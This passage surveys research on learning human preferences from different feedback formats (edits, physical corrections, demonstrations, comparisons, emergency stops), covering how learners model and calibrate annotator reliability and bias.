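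In medicine, editing removes many errors but may miss omissions. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that omissions may be especially hard to catch. The AI reviewers in Litvak's test also found omissions especially hard to catch. This is another reason to expect real edits to differ from the simulated ones in Jeong and colleagues' training data, where adding missing information made up 23% to 32% of GPT-5.5's decisions about content.

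Edit data can also leave out the worst drafts. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in real-world trials seldom used AI-drafted replies to patients, and nearly always had to edit those they did. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies. If a clinician ignores a poor draft and writes a new reply, the developer may have no edit to learn from. If the clinician keeps a long draft and corrects only its facts, a model trained on the result will learn to write long replies.

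### Pushes that change more than intended

A clinician who adds a test result to a draft does so deliberately, even if the model has no way of knowing the result. Someone who pushes a robot arm may change things by accident. Pushing the arm down to bring a cup closer to the table can also tilt the cup, and a robot that learns from the whole push will treat the tilt as part of the correction.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, developed a way to learn from pushes during a task and tested it in two studies, parts of which they had first published in 2017 and 2018. The robot scores a path by adding up features, such as closeness to the table and the angle of the cup, each multiplied by a weight. After a push, it does the following:

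1. It bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, and treats the result as the path the person wanted.
2. It compares the features of the two paths.
3. It raises the weight of every feature that the push increased and lowers the weight of every feature that the push decreased.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights and continues the task.

If $\theta$ is the list of weights, $\Phi$ the list of feature totals for a path, and $\alpha$ the size of each update, step 3 is

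$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\text{bent path}) - \Phi(\text{planned path})\big).$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and a push increases closeness to the table by 0.4 but makes the cup 0.1 less upright. The robot adds 0.4 to the weight for closeness, as the person wanted, but also subtracts 0.1 from the weight for keeping the cup upright. It may then plan to tilt the cup on the next part of the path.

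Losey and colleagues instead update only the feature that changed most, because they assume people correct one thing at a time. Here the robot would learn about closeness and ignore the tilt. This method fails when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If a clumsy push brings the cup 0.2 closer but makes it 0.3 less upright, the robot learns only from the accidental tilt.

#### Tests with people

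The first study tested whether robots should learn from pushes. Ten people corrected an arm that was carrying a cup at the wrong angle, too high, or over a laptop. One version yielded to each push and then returned to its original path, which was the standard approach at the time, while the other learned from the push. People used significantly less force and spent less time correcting the robot that learned. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other version, but did not find it more predictable.

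The second study compared updating one feature at a time with updating all of them. Twelve people each corrected the arm in two tasks. The robot carried the cup too high in both, and in one it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The table shows the results.

| Measure | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
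| Learned weights overall | No clear difference | Better |
| Angle of the cup on the final learned path | Better | Better |
| Height of the cup on the final learned path | Worse | Better |

Updating one feature at a time consistently kept the robot from learning the wrong thing about the angle. But when only the height was wrong, the robot learned the height less well, possibly because some pushes changed the angle more than the height and the robot ignored the change in height.

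Participants thought the robot that updated one feature at a time was better at learning what they meant, and that they had to undo less. But they did not feel significantly more successful at teaching it, and they spent about as much time and force on it as on the other version. They knew which version they were using and how it worked, which may have affected their pushes and their ratings. Nearly all the participants in the two studies had technical backgrounds. The researchers had also told them what the robot should do, so the studies show how well people can convey a known goal rather than their own preferences.

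Accidental changes do the most damage when they are always in the same direction. In a simulation, Losey and colleagues modelled a person who tended to pull the cup towards their own body when trying to lower it. The robot that updated every feature learned to move closer to the person, who then had to correct that movement. The person made corrections at 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 for the robot that updated one feature at a time. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two robots behaved identically.

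Both methods treat each push separately, even though some pushes only repair the side effects of earlier ones. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) presents a method that learns from a series of pushes together. If someone tilts a cup while lowering the arm and then straightens the cup, a robot that considers both pushes is more likely to infer that the tilt was an accident.

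## Giving several formats to the same learner

Just as a second push on a robot arm can correct the side effects of the first, feedback in a second format might correct the errors of another format, since someone who steers badly may still know which of two routes is better. A learner that receives both formats has to weight each by how reliable it is assumed to be. In Jeon and colleagues' description of feedback as a choice, the rationality coefficient β represents this assumed reliability, and researchers have often set it to 1 or another fixed value for every format.

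### Measuring reliability for each format

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether assuming a fixed rationality level does any harm. The task used a grid of 100 tiles in four colours, with a goal in one corner. The learner had to infer each colour's value from demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, or emergency stops, in which a person looks at a planned route and picks the point where the robot should halt.

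To measure β, the researchers give a person tasks whose reward the learner already knows and see how far the responses fall short. The estimate is the value that makes those responses most probable:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_\beta \sum_i \Big[\beta\, r(c_i) - \log \sum_{c \in C_i} \exp\big(\beta\, r(c)\big)\Big],$$

where $c_i$ is the person's response to task $i$, $C_i$ is the set of possible responses and $r$ is the known reward. In simulation, 20 responses per format gave estimates that were off by only about 0.05 on average.

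When the simulated people made many random errors, learners with a fitted β did much better than learners that assumed a β of 1, and about as well as learners that knew the true value. Assuming too high a β did much more harm than assuming too low a one. Suppose a person picks $c_h$ although $c^*$ was better. If $r^*$ is the true reward, then

$$P(c_h \mid r^*, \hat\beta) \le \exp\big(-\hat\beta\,[\,r^*(c^*) - r^*(c_h)\,]\big).$$

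The left side is the probability the learner would assign to this mistake if it had the correct reward. For a mistake that loses two points of reward, this probability is at most 37% at a β of 0.5, 14% at 1 and 0.005% at 5. A learner that assumes a β of 5 therefore treats one slip as strong evidence against the true reward, and favours rewards under which the slip was the right choice. A learner that assumes a low β leaves more rewards plausible. This does little harm if the person never errs, because the true reward is then among the best-fitting ones at any β.

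In the same simulations, underestimating β still made the inferred tile values less accurate, although the routes planned from them were about as good. It can also lead a learner to request the wrong kind of feedback.

### Short-sighted and optimistic teachers

Since β accounts only for random errors, Ghosal and colleagues also simulated demonstrators with systematic biases, about which the learner had no information. Short-sighted demonstrators gave too little weight to later rewards, and others attended mainly to the most intense moment of a route. Optimists overestimated the chance that a move would turn out well, and pessimists underestimated it.

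Fitting β helped with short-sightedness and attention to extremes. The researchers measured regret, which is 0 if the learner acts as well as possible and 1 if it does no better than moving at random. For demonstrators with both biases, average regret was 0.37 with β set to 1 and 0.11 with a fitted β. A learner with an exact model of the biases reached 0.05.

Fitting β did not help with optimism, because the best-fitting value varied from task to task. For short-sighted people, it was nearly the same whatever the tile values, so a value measured on one task carried over to the next. Strong optimism also produced routes that no set of tile values could explain well, even allowing for random error. All the candidate rewards fitted about equally badly, so the learner could not identify the true one.

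The method also failed on extreme short-sightedness, for almost the opposite reason. Random error could explain the behaviour well, but about equally well for every candidate reward. A good statistical fit on the calibration tasks therefore does not guarantee that the learner will recover what the person wants.

Some biases should affect only certain formats. Optimism, for example, should distort demonstrations but not comparisons of two finished routes, because only the demonstrator has to predict what each move will do. Short-sightedness affects both. Ghosal and colleagues make this argument, but short-sightedness was the only bias they tested in formats other than demonstrations. Fitting β substantially improved learning from short-sighted people's comparisons but hardly improved learning from their emergency stops.

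### When a comparison tells more than a demonstration

Ghosal and colleagues found that when people are equally reliable at both formats, a demonstration gives the learner more information than a comparison only if that reliability is high. Although a demonstrator chooses from every possible route, the best comparison was more informative at low values of β.

An invented example, simplified from one in the paper's appendix, shows why. Suppose a person cares about only one of ten tile colours, and the robot does not know which one or whether the person likes or dislikes it. The robot must distinguish between 20 possibilities, which takes 4.3 bits of information. Each colour has two opposite routes. If the person cares about that colour, one route is worth 2 points and the other −2; otherwise both are worth 0. Another 80 routes are always worth 0. The table shows how many bits the robot can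 expect to learn from one demonstration or from one comparison between the two routes for a single colour.

| β | One demonstration | One comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.10 |

At a β of 0.5, 79% of demonstrations follow one of the 80 uninformative routes. The comparison removes those routes from the choice, but the robot must guess which colour to ask about, and it guesses right only one time in ten. At a β of 2, demonstrations are far better because a reliable demonstrator goes straight to the colour that matters.

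A learner that can choose its questions therefore needs β both to pick the format and to interpret the answer. In one simulation, people were very reliable in comparisons (β of 10) and very unreliable in demonstrations (0.1). Assuming a β of 1 for every format hurt the learner mostly by making it ask for the wrong feedback. In another simulation, the learner assumed a β of 10 when the true values were between 0.1 and 1, and misinterpreting the answers hurt it more than asking for the wrong feedback. The common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons doesn't account for either problem.

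Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method with seven people. Each saw five sets of tile values and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each set. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard. The agent took six steps a second and kept moving in its last direction if the person pressed no key. Comparisons had no time limit, and the screen listed how many steps each route spent on each colour. The researchers fitted β on four sets of values and tested the learner on the fifth.

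Fitting improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were nearly always right, and it helped most when the learner could choose the format (p = 0.0001). These tests apparently compared 35 results from only seven people, so they probably overstate how certain the findings are. Because the researchers deliberately made demonstrations harder, the study shows that a learner can exploit a difference in difficulty between formats, but not that demonstrations are usually the harder format.

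Calibration is also easier in a grid than elsewhere, because participants could read the tile values off the screen. A developer can't display the true value of a chatbot answer, but could calibrate with questions that have checkable answers. However, people who are reliable on those questions may be less reliable on questions of tone or judgement.

### What an error-free teacher could convey

A theoretical result seems to favour comparisons much more strongly. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study machine teaching, in which a teacher who already knows the answer tries to convey it with as few examples as possible. They prove that unlimited comparisons constrain a reward more tightly than unlimited demonstrations, edits or emergency stops.

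In their analysis, every piece of feedback says that one path is at least as good as another. If $w$ is the list of weights that make up the reward and $\Phi$ the list of feature totals for a path, this rules out every $w$ that violates

$$w \cdot \big(\Phi(\text{preferred path}) - \Phi(\text{other path})\big) \ge 0.$$

Suppose route A is better than B, and B is better than C. A demonstration of A implies that A is better than both B and C, but not which of those two is better. Comparisons can establish all three orderings. They can also cover paths from different starting points, whereas an edit compares only paths that start in the same place. Comparisons could supply every constraint that the other formats supply, so the full set of comparisons rules out the most reward functions.

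The order changes when feedback is limited. In a small grid with two features, Larian and colleagues drew between one and 20 random pieces of feedback. Demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every amount, because a single demonstration implies that its path is better than many alternatives. Comparisons came close only with 15 or more pieces of feedback. This agrees with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that a single demonstration from a reliable person gives the learner more information.

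The proof assumes a teacher who knows the true reward and never makes a mistake, which corresponds to an infinite β. It also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already knows. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work.

Under those assumptions, a format that rules out more rewards is better. Real people make mistakes, though, and how much a format rules out does not determine how often it is wrong. Mistaken feedback rules out the true reward as firmly as correct feedback rules out a false one. For example, someone who always preferred the longer of two answers could, with unlimited comparisons, teach a model very precisely that length is what matters. The same person's demonstrations might leave the model less wrong because it would be less certain.

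The amount of information also depends on which questions the learner asks. In a simulated world with lava, randomly chosen comparisons were worse than emergency stops, because the simulated teacher tended to stop the robot just before it entered the lava, while two random paths seldom differed in how much lava they crossed. No format can teach a robot about something its surroundings never contain. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave a reward ambiguous in another, so their method chooses the environments before choosing the questions.

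### Six simulated formats

Metz and colleagues compared more formats in harder tasks. They simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. Four were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and edits. The other two were descriptions, which score a whole group of similar situations and actions, and comparisons between two such groups. For each kind, they trained a reward model on 10,000 examples and then used it to train an agent.

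No format was best in every task. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally did best, but demonstrations did better in a swimming task. Other formats often matched or beat ordinary comparisons, the format that developers use most. The success of descriptions is weak evidence about how well they would work when people give them, because each simulated description was the average true reward of its group. A person would first have to understand what a cluster of joint angles and motor commands had in common.

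When the researchers added noise, the reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost the most accuracy, measured as the correlation between their scores and the true reward. Models trained on descriptions were more stable. Models trained on demonstrations started with a lower correlation, and noise changed it less.

The correlation between a reward model and the true reward was a poor predictor of how well agents behaved. In a task with a simulated humanoid, agents performed almost as well as the experts although their reward models matched the true reward relatively poorly. A reward model trained on demonstrations learns to tell expert movement from random movement, which can guide an agent well without reproducing the true scores. In a task with a four-legged robot, the match was close but the agents still did badly, possibly because they reached situations that the recorded data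 did not cover. Moderate noise improved the behaviour of some agents, particularly those trained on edits.

A developer who picks a format by checking its reward model against known scores could therefore pick the wrong one. But the experiment is also weak evidence of how formats differ when people give the feedback. The researchers added random noise to the same underlying reward, then derived the ratings, comparisons and descriptions from it. For demonstrations, they added noise to the recorded movements instead. They did not simulate biases such as a rater growing more generous during a session or an editor staying too close to a draft. The results show how much random error affects each kind of training, but leave open whether one format can correct the bias of another.

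### Which errors cancel

The simplest way to combine formats is to train a reward model on each and average their scores. Metz and colleagues tried this with all six formats. In one running task, the average did as well as the best single format. In a walking task, it did no better than a typical single format, and sometimes worse. Pairs looked more promising in an early experiment on the running task, where every pair that left out edits, the weakest format there, did better than either of its formats alone.

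Averaging reduces errors that are independent in the two formats, as well as systematic errors that lean in opposite directions. If both formats lean the same way, the error in the average falls between their two errors. In the invented kettle example, ratings alone put the better answer ahead by 0.55 points and comparisons alone put it behind by 0.5. Averaging the two scores puts it ahead by 0.025, which is better than using comparisons alone but worse than using ratings alone.

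Whether two formats share an error depends largely on where the error comes from. Errors in how a person gives feedback tend to stay in one format. Clumsy steering spoils a demonstration but doesn't affect a comparison, and a habit of scoring everything generously raises ratings but cancels out when the person compares options. Errors in what a person knows or can see affect every format. The annotators who could not tell that a simulated hand only appeared to grasp an object would have made the same mistake in a rating or a critique, so asking them in a second format would have seemed to confirm it.

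The preference for longer answers, for example, falls between these cases. It appears in both ratings and comparisons, possibly with different strength, so combining the two formats can weaken it but not remove it.

There is slight evidence that formats complement each other for language models. Adding comparisons to ratings raised Wang and colleagues' RewardBench score by less than a point, but the same annotators had given both, so the two formats probably contained similar errors.

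Training on one format after another can also lose information. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) warns that a system that learns from demonstrations and preferences in the usual ways may forget, or never use, information that only the demonstrations contained.

Even errors that differ between formats don't automatically cancel. If a person's demonstrations suggest that distance from other people is unimportant and their comparisons suggest that it matters, the conflict shows that one of them is misleading. Averaging the two gives an estimate somewhere in between, when it would be better to know which format to trust on that point.

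### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) try to supply that knowledge. They start from the premise that people can't attend to everything while demonstrating a task. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. A learner that forms its initial beliefs from such demonstrations mistakes this inattention for a preference, then uses its first comparisons to correct the mistake.

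Their robot first sorts the task's features into those the demonstrations covered well, those they neglected, and those that are irrelevant. An earlier method by the same researchers identifies the neglected features from how the demonstrations vary, and a language model picks out the irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple. The robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the well-covered features, starts from scratch on the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones hardly matter. It then chooses the comparisons that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, which are mainly about the neglected features.

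The robot can also tell the person what it is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on that. To interpret the answer, it gives each feature $l$ its own rationality coefficient:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\, \phi_l(A)\big)}{\exp\big(\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\, \phi_l(A)\big) + \exp\big(\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\, \phi_l(B)\big)},$$

where $\phi_l(A)$ is the amount of feature $l$ in path $A$ and $w_l$ its weight in the reward. Setting $\beta_l$ to 0 means that the person ignored the feature. If the robot has asked about distance to the person, the answer then changes nothing it believes about the laptop.

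In simulation, this starting point outperformed trusting the demonstrations on every feature by 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten. Twelve people who had been told what the robot should achieve then answered comparisons about the coffee task. Correcting the robot's initial beliefs and explaining to people what to focus on each improved the learned reward significantly, and the two worked better together. The explanation also made the comparisons easier to answer.

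The human study gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so it did not test whether the robot could identify them itself. If the robot wrongly lists a feature as neglected, it discards good information. Failing to list a neglected feature may be harder to catch. The students in Basu and colleagues' simulator followed other cars more closely than many of them liked as passengers. If they did so consistently, a robot that looks for variation would probably treat the following distance as well taught and not ask about it.

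Directing people's attention to one feature also has a drawback, because the robot can't learn from their answers how to weigh that feature against the rest. One participant was unsure how much priority to give it. In simulations with a single neglected feature, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot learns, but have not tested this.

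Comparisons took less physical effort than demonstrations. On a standard workload questionnaire, participants who gave comparisons rated the physical demand at 3.8, while a separate group who gave further demonstrations by moving the arm rated it at 31.7. The difference in overall workload was not statistically significant.

### Adjusting β for each judgement

A person may also be reliable on one question and biased on the next within a single format. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every comparison its own β. An AI judge looks at the question and the two answers and estimates the probability $D$ that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The coefficient is then

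$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta - D)}},$$

where $\theta$ sets the point at which trust falls to one half and $k$ how abruptly it falls. In the main experiment $\theta$ was 0.4 and $k$ was 30. A choice with a 30% estimated chance of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with a 50% chance gets 0.05, so the method comes close to deleting the suspect comparisons.

The researchers constructed the labels instead of collecting them from people. They took about 29,000 test questions covering 29 biases, such as anchoring, paired the least biased answer to each with the most biased one, and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. A small language model trained on these labels with a fixed β chose the less biased answer about 1.7% of the time. With a separate β for each judgement, it did so 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any training.

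The fixed β failed because three in four labels were wrong, and reducing β for all of them weakens the signal without changing its direction. The same thing happens if the judge considers only whether a question is likely to provoke bias, because right and wrong choices on that question then lose the same weight and the wrong ones still outnumber the right ones. In a smaller experiment, a β based only on the question gave 9.4% correct answers, no better than a fixed β, while one based on the chosen answer gave 54.6%. When β depends on the chosen answer, three biased labels at 0.05 each count for roughly 0.15 in total in early training, against 0.95 for the one correct label.

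The improvement therefore comes from the judge, which supplies outside information about which choices are wrong. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, the share rose by at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which the judge systematically picked the wrong answer, and reversed its verdicts on those biases. They chose $\theta$ and $k$ using questions whose better answer they knew.

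This makes the method most useful for errors that people make and AI models can recognise, such as fallacies about probability. It is less promising for biases towards length, formatting or a confident tone, because AI judges often have these biases at least as strongly as people do. A judge with the same bias would not flag the annotator's choice and would leave β high.

Horter and colleagues also acknowledge that it can be paternalistic to decide that people did not mean what they chose. The risk is small for a probability question, which has a correct answer. But if two people disagree about whether a reply is too blunt, assigning one of them a lower β just gives the judge's opinion more weight than that person's.
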